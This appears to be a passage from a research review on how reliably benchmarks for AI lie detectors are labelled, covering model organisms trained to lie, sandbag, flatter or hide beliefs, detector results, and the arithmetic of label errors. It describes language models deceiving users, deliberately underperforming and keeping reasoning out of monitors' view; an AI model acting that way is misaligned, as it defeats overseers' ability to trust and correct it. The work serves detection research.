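The search also limits what such a benchmark can contain. TraceDance covers only behaviours with signs that a program can look for, because reading every session would cost too much. The system failed even on some concrete requests, including one about file paths written directly into code, where it could not reliably separate inappropriate paths from acceptable ones. Strategic deception has no agreed outward sign, and a skilled deceiver would presumably avoid leaving one. Any collection made this way would over-represent the lies that are easiest to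 find, which would inflate the score of a detector that relied on the same signs.

Privacy also makes outside checks difficult. Min and colleagues removed identifying details from the sessions before using them and do not release the sessions, so other researchers cannot relabel the items as they could with a staged benchmark, which can be published in full.

### Other ways round the problem

One alternative to labelling intent is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, which is how Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) define lying in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and for simple facts a tester can often establish what a model believes by asking in several ways. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising but find the same three problems in it. A model trained to give a wrong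 answer after a trigger phrase may believe that the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line spoken in character counts as a false statement. The approach also misses some deception, such as mentioning only one of two conflicting meeting dates.

*AgentDecept* (2026) goes further and leaves belief out of the label. An automatic auditor compares an agent's report with the record of its run, and marks the report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome. An honest report of failure is not marked as deceptive. The auditor must cite evidence from the run and can abstain. These labels are much easier to defend, and they may be enough for a developer who wants accurate reports. But a careless misreport and a calculated one can get the same label, so a high score would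 not show that a detector can recognise a scheming model.

The chain of thought can supply the missing evidence of intent. If a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, few people would dispute the label. Smith and colleagues regard such labels as sound for current models, whose most sophisticated known deceptions still depend on written reasoning. The negative labels are weaker, because any deception that the model does not write down is labelled "honest". The benchmark therefore cannot distinguish a detector that responds to deception from one that responds only to talk about it. Future models may also reason without readable text, or hide their plans within that text.

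Researchers can instead train a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it. One method is to train it on many invented documents in which a false claim is true, in the hope that it will come to believe the claim. The researchers then have to check whether it does by asking it the same questions they would ask any other model. Smith and colleagues cite work in which the method implanted the belief in some cases but not others, and Cooney and colleagues later reported that trained models often do not believe the opposite of what they say. Training the model to hide its lies more stubbornly makes the belief harder to confirm, because the model will no longer reveal it when asked. A belief that affects other behaviour would be easier to confirm. For instance, a model that has learned the user's gender may adapt its answers to it even if it refuses to say what the gender is.

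Some researchers hope that a detector developed on simple staged lies will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can test this without some confidently labelled strategic lies, and that a developer would need such evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm. They do not predict that the detector will fail. Experiments can measure how well scores carry over from one kind of staged lie to another, but this does not test whether the detector works on strategic lies.

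Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels on individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game in which successful lying helps a player win, and only one of them has the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is giving it useful information. The game must be chosen carefully. In Werewolf, the players who are secretly werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector that had only learned to recognise werewolves would also help its owner win. Current models may also need a private scratchpad to lie well, and an opponent who could read it would probably spot the lies without any other detector.

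## Whether constructed items have the property their labels name

An author-fixed label can be checked later. In the invented benchmark, that would mean looking for evidence that the model in each of the 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive" believed something other than what it said. Several teams made such checks in 2026, mostly on benchmarks for lie detectors. The evidence supported some labels well, but others rested on an assumption that nobody had tested.

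### Models trained to say something false

The UK AI Security Institute study of June 2026 examined such labels most closely. Cooney and colleagues define a lie by what the model believes, without requiring the intent to deceive that the everyday meaning usually includes. They do require the model to know, in the conversation where it lies, that it is lying. In some earlier work, it was enough for the model to hold the contrary belief in some context.

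Whether a model organism is lying depends on what it believes. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) until it says that the sky is green. If it still believes that the sky is blue, it is lying. But the training may have convinced it that the sky is green, or taught it to produce "green" as a reflex, with no sense of asserting anything false. It gives the same answer in all three cases. Smith and colleagues warned that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's actions and not its beliefs.

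Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven publicly available families of model organisms and asked what evidence their makers had offered of the models' beliefs. For three families, the makers had shown only that the models behaved as intended. One of the three contains models that perform badly on tests unless the prompt includes a password. Its makers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", the term for underperforming on purpose.

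In three other families, the evidence did not rule out that the model had only learned a reflex. A Taboo model, for example, gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. Its makers took this as a sign that the model knows the word, but it may have learned only which hints to give. The evidence was strongest for Gender Secret, in which a model treats the user as a man or a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Its makers had tested it on questions where gender mattered only indirectly.

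Many of these organisms start from Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model that seems to have little self-knowledge. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four hidden habits it had never been trained to have. It confessed to them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. If a model confesses to habits it doesn't have, its denials of habits it does have are weak evidence of lying. Where a detector failed to flag the older organisms, it may therefore have been right, though these results don't prove that the organisms lack the beliefs in question.

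### Thirteen organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues trained their own organisms so that they could defend the labels. They started from two Qwen models that reason in text before answering, and used seven designs. One fabricates citations on AI safety questions, one steers users away from anything that harms animals, one promotes itself, and one flatters users who seem to be researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Two hold a hidden belief that the user is female or male. The last deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions asked in English. One of the 14 combinations of model and design did not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13.

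The training went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour. It told the model to think about the behaviour openly in its chain of thought but deny it in its answers.
2. A Claude model wrote about 2,000 questions, some meant to bring out the behaviour and some to mark its limits.
3. The Qwen model answered them under the system prompt, and GPT-5.5 made small edits for consistency.
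4. The researchers removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the Qwen model on the edited transcripts, so that it would behave as if the prompt were still there.

The Gender Secret test set has 78 questions about the user's gender, which the model organism should answer with a lie, and 80 about things it really does not know, such as the user's age or hair colour.

Cooney and colleagues checked for the hidden belief mainly by discarding any response whose chain of thought gave no clear sign of it. In a typical response that passed, the model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then writes that it has no information about the user's gender.

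However, the training transcripts contained this kind of reasoning, so a model might have learned to recite it. The researchers therefore tried tasks that were not in the training data and that depend on the belief without asking about it. In one, the user asks for a French translation of a sentence beginning "Yesterday I went to the bakery". The French verb form depends on the speaker's gender, and the model trained to believe that the user is female wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending.

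The Qwen 3.6 organisms acted on the gender they had learned in 78% of such tasks, and the Qwen 3.5 organisms in 60%. An earlier male organism did so in 49%, and an earlier female one assumed that the user was male in 23%. Even a fully consistent model would not reach 100%, because many of the tasks have good answers that assume no gender. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperformance on 94% of new problems. Cooney and colleagues did not run this test on the seven organisms with the other four designs, so the evidence for those labels comes from the chain of thought.

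### What happened to the detectors

Three of the four detectors scored much lower on these organisms than on models prompted to lie. The table gives medians. ROC AUC measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers, so it does not depend on a threshold.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | ROC AUC, prompted | ROC AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
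| Probe from earlier work | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, the judge that reads the chain of thought, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

The size of each drop is less certain than it appears in the table. In the study's results for individual models, the Did-You-Lie probe scores 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies from the two original Qwen models, and the question-based classifier scores 0.76 and 0.80. Measured from these scores, the probe's drop is larger than the one calculated from the medians, and the classifier's is smaller.

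The thresholds explain part of the failure. In the invented benchmark, a detector that flagged five deceptive transcripts and one honest one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it scored most of the unflagged lies above the honest transcripts. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of a set of ordinary responses, which evidently worked poorly for the organisms. The earlier probe still scored a lie above an honest answer three times in four.

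The organisms also lie about themselves, whereas the prompted models lie about trivia. To separate the effect of topic from that of fine-tuning, Cooney and colleagues gave the Gender Secret system prompt to a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The earlier probe and the question-based classifier scored 0.50 and 0.51, so they seem to miss this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later drop. Fine-tuning might have made the lie harder to detect or turned the denial into a habit that is no longer a lie.

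### A check that favours one detector

The judge's score of 0.82 is inflated by how the lies were selected. The judge reads the chain of thought, and Cooney and colleagues kept only lies in which the chain of thought revealed the belief. This removed lies that the judge would probably have missed, and the study acknowledges that this favours the judge.

Any filter for lies has this difficulty, because labelling a statement as a lie requires establishing that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. A lie can therefore enter the benchmark only if some method already catches it in some setting. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity. A model that kept its belief out of both its chain of thought and its behaviour would never have its lies labelled, although a developer would have most reason to fear such a model. Some labels that passed the filter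 may also be wrong, in which case even a perfect detector would score below 1.00.

### A second look at the same organisms

Low scores on the organisms could mean that the detectors were weak or that the labels were false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) helps distinguish these explanations. The researchers trained new probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half containing falsehoods, then tested them on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one of their own. They asked each organism about a hidden goal it had, so that a denial was a lie, and about goals it did not have, so that a denial was honest. The probes worked without the chain of thought.

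A probe trained on unrelated falsehoods had a ROC AUC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, and of 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms. It could hardly score this well if the labels were arbitrary. A much simpler measure, the probability the model assigns to admitting that its answer was untruthful, did about as well across the eight. For most of these organisms, the label probably names something real, which the June detectors picked up only weakly.

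The probes might still have reacted to any subject the model was specially trained on, whether or not it was lying. The eighth organism provides some evidence against this. When its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, it steers answers about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. It behaves normally with users on the free tier. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, even though the training and the question were the same.

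Whether the denials to free users are lies depends on whose belief counts. An author who labelled by training would say the model has the goal and is lying about it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not believe it has the goal. If so, the label would be "honest" under Cooney and colleagues' definition, which depends on what the model knows in the current conversation.

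ROC AUC was only 0.63 for the remaining organism, which makes deliberate mathematical mistakes, even though it had the strongest results on Cooney and colleagues' held-out tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is right and that the model may not believe it has the goal when merely asked about it. When they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, ROC AUC rose to 0.93.

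That result fits their explanation but does not settle the matter, because an example of the behaviour also adds evidence against the denial to the transcript, and the probes were trained on falsehoods that contradict their own transcripts. The researchers also kept only denials in which a monitor found signs of lying in the chain of thought. Either the model was reciting reasoning it had learned in training, or it was lying and the probe missed it. A low score cannot always count against the label, because then no test could show that a probe had failed.

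### Whether belief survives the prompt or the training

Another way to test these labels is to measure whether a model's internal representation of what is true changes along with its words. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters such as Darwin. They took probes trained to tell true statements from false ones and applied them to claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light.

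A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time, but it changed the model's representation of the truth very little. Fine-tuning on answers in character also changed it little, moving the character's false beliefs by 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When challenged, the model defended these beliefs only 14% of the time. A more thorough method of character training moved the beliefs by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time.

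These results make it less likely that a prompt to lie replaces the model's belief, at least for settled facts about the world. They do not cover a model's beliefs about its own identity, which matter in the case where Gemini claimed to be Qwen. They also do not show whether a line spoken in character counts as a lie. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

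Even models trained with the same recipe can differ in whether they have the labelled property. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes Qwen 3.6 27B models fine-tuned to assert false facts, and measures how strongly each model still favours the true version internally. This differed from fact to fact, so two models trained the same way could deserve different labels, one for lying and the other for being mistaken.

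### Labels that depend on an answer key

Some benchmarks infer belief from whether a model can answer a question correctly. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues did this in *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of tests for lie detectors. Its Harm Pressure Choice items are labelled as follows:

1. The question comes from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems.
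2. The model answers it in several harmless phrasings. If it gives the answer marked correct, the benchmark treats this as its belief.
3. The model answers again after the user states a harmful purpose, such as building a biological weapon.
4. If it now gives a wrong answer, the label is "lie", on the theory that the model is trying to avoid helping. If it gives the right one, the label is "honest".

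A related setting, Harm Pressure Knowledge Report, asks the model only whether it knows the answer. A denial counts as deceptive if the model has already shown that it does know, as Moustafa, Feser and Mai explain in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a subset in which every response, honest or deceptive, denies knowledge, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising a denial. This makes the test harder, but it also makes the label depend heavily on the answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that knows the real answer will seem not to know it, and its false denial will be labelled honest.

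Cooney and colleagues asked a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, to check WMDP's questions and answer key. It flagged 20% of the questions as having a wrong answer marked correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having no right answer. In their own spot checks, they found a similarly high rate of problems, and they suggest that roughly a third of WMDP may be mislabelled.

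Cooney and colleagues then had a helpful-only model review all the Harm Pressure Choice transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the answer marked correct in 13% of the items labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. Because the reviewer was a model, its disagreement does not prove that an answer was marked wrongly. When Cooney and colleagues audited a separate version of the test built by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, the automated check called one label incorrect, but they judged the label to be right. The check also flagged another 15 questions as possibly ambiguous. The audit mostly supported the labels in that version, so the method itself may be sound when the questions are good.

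The auditor also judged whether the marked answer was right, not whether the model lied. A model that believes a wrong answer and gives a different one under pressure has still said something it believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues instructed the judge in their own study to count such a statement as a lie even if it happened to be true. So the 34% figure doesn't measure the share of wrong "lie" labels, and the study doesn't establish how much the disagreements matter.

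The difference between 13% and 34% is still hard to dismiss. A model often has no firm opinion on a faulty question. It might match the answer key a few times by luck, then switch to another option when the wording changes, and the rule would count the switch as a lie. A result from Moustafa and colleagues fits this explanation. Using Mistral Small, they trained a probe on half of each setting's own labels and tested it on the other half, to estimate how well a probe could do in ideal conditions. ROC AUC was at least 0.94 in three Liars' Bench settings, but 0.75 and 0.82 in Harm Pressure Choice, depending on the layer used. Wrong labels would lower the scores in this way, but so would lies that leave only a faint trace in the model's activations.

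Labels can be defined without an answer key. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses 146 harm-pressure items and labels an item positive if the model changed its answer under harmful pressure, whichever answer was correct, so mistakes in WMDP's answer key don't affect the label. But models also change their answers at random, as Hopkins and colleagues found with sycophancy, so using this label still requires evidence that the pressure caused the change.

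### Labels that a second reader could not reproduce

Labels can also be doubtful when nobody has to infer a belief. For *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write 8,376 multiple-choice items on 28 tendencies, such as cooperativeness and risk aversion. Each item is stored with a label that gives a range for one tendency on a scale from −3 to +3. An agent whose tendency falls within that range should still choose the correct option.

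In one example from the scoring guide for cooperativeness, an agent can process data on a shared cluster in an hour or alone in five hours, missing a deadline and losing $500. The guide sets the lower end of the range at −1. An agent with a mild preference for working alone should still choose the cluster, while one with a stronger preference would not.

A second model, GPT-5.1, used the scoring guide to give each item a range without seeing the stored one. Its range matched the stored range exactly for 2,556 of the 8,374 items with a usable reply (30.5%), and both ends were within one level of the stored ones for 83.2%. On average, 80% of the levels in either range were in both.

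These last two figures are less reassuring than they look, because the generator used only six ranges, in equal numbers. A rater that always answered "−2 to +2" without reading the items would be within one level at both ends for two-thirds of them. One that always gave the same stored range would be exactly right for a sixth. GPT-5.1 did better than that overall, but its exact agreement varied from 7.7% for the range 0 to +3 to 59.7% for −2 to +3. Among the largest sets of items, it was 6.2% for psychopathy and 62.1% for cooperativeness.

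The second model did not confuse the two ends of the scale, so the items appear to lean in the direction their labels state, but their exact degree is in doubt. Romero and colleagues say there is no ground truth, and since one model wrote the labels and another rated the items, it is unclear from a mismatch whether the label or the rating is wrong.

Human readers have had similar trouble with hard items. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators labelled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of safe and harmful requests to language models. Their labels matched the dataset's on 72% of the prompts, and most of the mismatches were on adversarial prompts, which try to get round a model's safeguards. The researchers had selected difficult prompts, so the 28% mismatch rate is not an error rate for the whole dataset. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another, with a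 kappa of 0.55.

The transcripts on which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes had a far lower rate of wrong labels, estimated at 0.74%. This estimate also came from a model, and other model judges had already filtered the set, so the true rate could be higher. But a low rate is plausible because in most of these items, the conversation already contains the fact that the model contradicts. If an assistant gives a wrong answer and then replies "Yes" when asked whether it answered accurately, a reader can find the falsehood without knowing anything about that particular model.

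### Answer keys written by experts

Audits of ability benchmarks offer a parallel, although they don't evaluate detectors. The labels in these benchmarks should be among the easiest to get right, because specialists prepared problems that have definite answers. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems.

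SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software and uses test programs to check the fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark.

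OpenAI looked where models had failed, since faulty tests are most likely to be found there. The Harm Pressure rule unintentionally makes a similar selection. It labels an item a "lie" only when the model's answer differs from the answer key, so questions with a wrong key can be overrepresented among the lies.

### Which labels held up

Labels that record an author's own action have proved the most accurate. The false calculator results in Adeniji and colleagues' study all reproduced on replay, and nobody has found a benchmark whose author wrongly recorded telling a model to lie.

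Labels for properties visible in the text held up when checked, provided the cases were clear. This was true of HateCheck, where annotators disputed the labels on fewer than 1% of the texts, and of the falsehoods that contradict their own transcripts. Labels that required a fine distinction were less reliable. In ATBench, Li and colleagues had to correct far more of the detailed labels than of the safe-or-unsafe ones. Answer keys that require specialist knowledge were also less reliable than one would expect given that experts wrote them.

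The evidence for belief labels is mixed. More than one method now supports the labels of most of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues built, but the older families still lack such support, and many of the Harm Pressure lies are in doubt. Every belief that passed the checks had appeared in a chain of thought, a translation or an answer to a neutral question. A belief that a model concealed everywhere would have failed every check, and no benchmark contains such a belief with a defensible label.

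## How label errors change precision and recall

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is, depending on how many labels are wrong and whether the detector makes mistakes on the same items as the author.

Let *a* be the share of "deceptive" labels that are wrong and *b* the share of "honest" labels that are wrong. In Harm Pressure Choice, a model reviewer disputed the answer key for 34% of the lies and 13% of the honest answers. A disputed key is not always a wrong label, but the two figures will do as an illustration. With a = 0.34 and b = 0.13, the 200 transcripts of the invented benchmark divide as follows:

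| | Labelled deceptive | Labelled honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly deceptive | 66 | 13 | 79 |
| Truly honest | 34 | 87 | 121 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The detector flags 90 transcripts in the first column and 10 in the second. Its true precision and recall depend on how those flags are split between the two rows, but the benchmark does not record which row each transcript belongs to.

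### The score of a perfect detector

A perfect detector flags the 79 transcripts that are truly deceptive and nothing else. Of these, 66 have the label "deceptive" and 13 the label "honest". Its measured recall is 66/100, or 0.66, and its measured precision is 66/79, or about 0.84. When the two labels are equally common, the general formulas are:

measured recall = 1 − a

measured precision = (1 − a) / (1 − a + b)

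The benchmark charges this detector with 34 misses and 13 false alarms, and all 47 are the author's mistakes.

### If the flags depend only on the label

If the detector in the running example responds only to whatever led the author to choose the label, it is equally likely to flag a lie and an honest answer among transcripts with the same label. On average, 66% of its 90 flags in the "deceptive" column fall on real lies, or 59.4, and 13% of its 10 flags in the "honest" column do, or 1.3. It therefore catches 60.7 lies with 100 flags, so its true precision is about 0.61. There are 79 lies in total, so its true recall is 60.7/79, or about 0.77.

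Writing *r* for the measured recall and *f* for the measured false positive rate, and again with equal numbers of each label:

true precision = [(1 − a)r + bf] / (r + f)

true recall = [(1 − a)r + bf] / (1 − a + b)

Precision falls more than recall here because nine in ten flags are in the column where a third of the labels are wrong. The actual false positive rate is 39.3/121, or 0.32, compared with 0.10 when measured against the benchmark's labels.

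### Bounds without any assumption

The detector may not behave that way, but the table limits its true precision and recall however it works. The detector left ten transcripts labelled "deceptive" unflagged. Anywhere from none to all of those ten were real lies, so it caught between 56 and 66 of the 66 lies in that column. Its ten flags in the other column caught between zero and ten of the 13 lies there. In total, its 100 flags caught between 56 and 76 of the 79 lies, which puts true precision between 0.56 and 0.76 and true recall between about 0.71 and 0.96.

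The number of lies caught, as a share of 100, always lies between these two values:

lowest = max(0, r − a) + max(0, f + b − 1)

highest = min(r, 1 − a) + min(f, b)

Dividing by r + f gives the bounds on precision, and dividing by 1 − a + b gives those on recall. Precision and recall rise and fall together, so the detector cannot have both the lowest precision and the highest recall. The measured recall of 0.90 is within its bounds, but the measured precision of 0.90 is well outside its own, so the true precision cannot be 0.90 with these error rates.

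Medical researchers face the same problem when they judge a new test against an older one that is sometimes wrong. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2022) derives bounds of this kind and proves that they are the narrowest the data allow. One example in the paper has the same proportions as the invented benchmark: 45% of people positive on both tests, 45% negative on both and 5% in each of the other cells. If the older test is right for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, so that a tenth of its labels are wrong, the new test could be right for anything from 80% to 100% of each group.

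The range narrows if the researcher can defend an assumption about how the errors are related. One such assumption, which Obradović calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", is that when the reference is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to be wrong in the same way. In the invented benchmark, the detector would then have flagged at most six of the 13 lies that the author labelled honest, so true precision could be no higher than 0.72 and true recall no higher than 0.91. The lower bounds do not change.

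Rapid COVID tests show how the assumption can be plausible. Manufacturers compared them with laboratory PCR tests, usually on swabs from the same part of the nose or throat. If an infected person had no virus at that spot, both tests would miss the infection and this would count as a success. One widely used rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections in the final results of its authorisation study. Obradović estimates that it really missed between 20% and 23.9%, assuming that PCR misses a tenth of infections and never gives a false positive.

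### Why the example detector must share the author's errors

Suppose instead that the detector's mistakes have nothing to do with the author's. It flags some fixed share *R* of true lies and some fixed share *F* of truly honest transcripts, whichever label the author gave them. Each column of the benchmark is a mixture of the two kinds, so:

measured recall = (1 − a)R + aF

measured false positive rate = bR + (1 − b)F

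Substituting the observed 0.90 and 0.10 and solving for R and F gives a true recall of 1.41 and a true false positive rate of −0.10, both of which are impossible.

The "deceptive" column has only 66 real lies, so at least 24 of the detector's 90 flags there fell on honest transcripts. That is at least 71% of the 34 honest transcripts that the author mislabelled. In the other column, the detector flagged at most 10 of the 87 honest transcripts that the author labelled correctly, or 11%. It therefore flags mislabelled honest transcripts at least six times as often as correctly labelled ones. The gap is far too large to be chance, so the detector must be making many of the same mistakes as the author.

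A detector could have learned to repeat the author's label errors in several ways, all of which produce the same score. Its developers may have trained it on labels from the same author. It may react to the instruction to lie, which the author also used to assign labels, even where the model did not lie. It may also have learned the author's habits of wording in the constructed text.

A benchmark like this puts detectors in the wrong order:

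| Detector | Measured precision | Measured recall | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every real lie and nothing else | 0.84 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Running example | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.71–0.96 |
| Flags whatever the author labelled deceptive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The perfect detector scores lowest on both precision and recall. If a team kept tuning its detector to score higher on this benchmark, past a certain point it would be training the detector to reproduce the author's labeling mistakes.

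### Independent errors usually lower the score

If the detector's errors really are independent of the author's, given the truth, the damage is more orderly. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove a result that can be written as:

measured balanced accuracy = (1 − a − b) × true balanced accuracy + (a + b)/2

With the illustrative error rates, measured balanced accuracy is 0.53 times the true figure plus 0.235. A detector at chance still scores 0.5, a perfect one scores 0.765, and scores in between also move towards 0.5. The same formula holds for ROC AUC. The example detector's measured balanced accuracy of 0.90 is above the 0.765 ceiling, which also shows that its errors cannot be independent of the label errors.

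The formula also implies that independent label errors don't change how detectors rank by balanced accuracy or ROC AUC, but they can change the ranking by recall. Suppose one detector has a true recall of 0.90 and a true false positive rate of 0.05, while a second has 0.85 and 0.30. Against the illustrative labels, their measured recall is 0.61 and 0.66. The second detector appears to catch more lies because it flags more honest transcripts, some of which are mislabeled "deceptive". Balanced accuracy still ranks the first detector higher, at 0.73 against 0.65.

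If label errors are independent of the detector's errors, measured recall is unaffected when every "deceptive" label is right and only some "honest" labels are wrong. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) gives formulas that confirm this. In the invented benchmark, suppose the author had missed five lies and made no other mistake. The detector's true recall would be 0.90, and its true precision would be about 0.945, slightly higher than measured. Labels taken from a model's chain of thought plausibly have this one-sided kind of error, but a judge that reads the same chain of thought will tend to miss the same lies that it doesn't reveal, so the judge's errors are not independent of the label errors.

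Independent label errors mostly mean that a larger test is needed. With the illustrative rates, a real difference between two detectors shrinks to 53% of its size, so it takes roughly three and a half times as many transcripts to tell it from chance. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many imperfectly labelled items are worth one perfectly labelled item on average. They found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates, which supports using cheap labels. But the result requires a known rate of label error and a classifier that is statistically independent of the labeller. Without that independence, Lam and Stork give only upper and lower bounds, which Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, describe as wide.

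### Shared errors raise it

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses a constructed example to show how shared errors change measured recall, which medicine calls sensitivity. A new test that detects 80% of actual cases is compared with a reference test that detects only half of them and never gives a false positive. If the two tests err independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, its measured sensitivity rises to 96%, even though the reference test's accuracy is unchanged.

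Even a classifier with no skill can score well against imperfect labels. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated classifiers scored against imperfect references. One that was no better than a coin toss reached a fairly high Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarizes all four cells of the two-by-two table and which some researchers recommend because poor classifiers rarely score well on it. A classifier with no skill can score this high only if its mistakes coincide with those of the reference.

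Once *a* and *b* are known, the two equations for R and F are easy to solve, but the answers are reliable only if the detector's errors are independent of the label errors. For the example detector, the answers are impossible, so the problem is visible. A detector with a more modest score may produce plausible answers that are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 65 of the transcripts labelled "deceptive" and 15 of those labelled "honest". If its errors are independent of the label errors, its true recall is 0.97 and its true false positive rate is 0.03. If its flags depend only on the label, the same counts imply a true recall of 0.57 and a false positive rate of 0.29. The benchmark contains nothing that distinguishes these two cases. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports simulations in which every correction method tested performed poorly when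 the errors of the test and the reference were related.

### Evidence from corrected benchmarks

Researchers who correct a benchmark's labels can see whether the errors had raised or lowered the scores. Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability rather than tests of detectors, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

Label errors have often made strong models score too low. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) re-examined a test of 4,917 items that ask which sense of a word a sentence uses. A panel of models picked out 363 doubtful labels, and human adjudicators changed 211 of them. The changes made 190 more of GPT-5.5's answers correct and 5 incorrect, a net gain of 185 items, or nearly four points of accuracy, for the OpenAI model. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports a smaller effect in a test of which of two answers people prefer. A model judge confirmed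 191 errors among 8,535 items, and repairing the test raised the accuracy of a model trained on uncleaned data from 68.45% to 69.18%.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a case in the other direction. They collected 114 models' answers to seven benchmarks and looked for items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the official answer, since ability should help on a correctly labelled item. A model reviewed the 200 most suspicious items and judged 95% of them to be mislabelled. Most reward models, which score other models' answers during training, agreed with about 38% of the wrong labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks highly on a public leaderboard, agreed with 78%.

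If one item in 25 were mislabelled, that extra agreement would add 1.6 points of accuracy, enough to matter near the top of a leaderboard. If a third were mislabelled, it would add about 13. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have optimised it too closely for them, but they cannot tell which from the answers alone. They also report that wrong labels most often came from the way the benchmark was built. For example, one benchmark makes a bad answer by injecting an error into a good one, then presents the good answer tersely and the bad one in detail. The detailed answer can end up better despite the error, but the terse one is still labelled as the better answer.

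These searches find wrong labels by looking for items on which capable models disagree with the label, so they rarely find mistakes that the models share with the author. The corrected items are therefore weighted towards errors that lowered strong models' scores. This selection is part of the reason most corrections raise those scores.

### When rankings change

Even a small rate of label errors can reverse the ranking of very accurate systems. Cormack and Kołcz give the example of two spam filters, with true error rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, scored against labels of which 6% are wrong. If the better filter never errs on a mislabelled message, its errors add to the label errors and it appears to be wrong 6.5% of the time. If all the weaker filter's errors fall on mislabelled messages, each cancels a label error, so it appears to be wrong 5.0% of the time and looks clearly better than the more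 accurate filter.

The best-known study of the question, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined the test sets of ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. An algorithm flagged likely mistakes by comparing the labels with a model's predictions, and five crowd workers judged each flagged label that the researchers checked. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Despite the paper's title, correcting or removing the wrong labels in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, hardly changed the ranking of 34 image classifiers.

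The reversal appeared only when Northcutt and colleagues scored the classifiers on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large model, ranked first of the 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. They conclude that larger models reproduce more of the systematic errors in the labels. They estimate that ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled images made up 9% of the test instead of about 3%.

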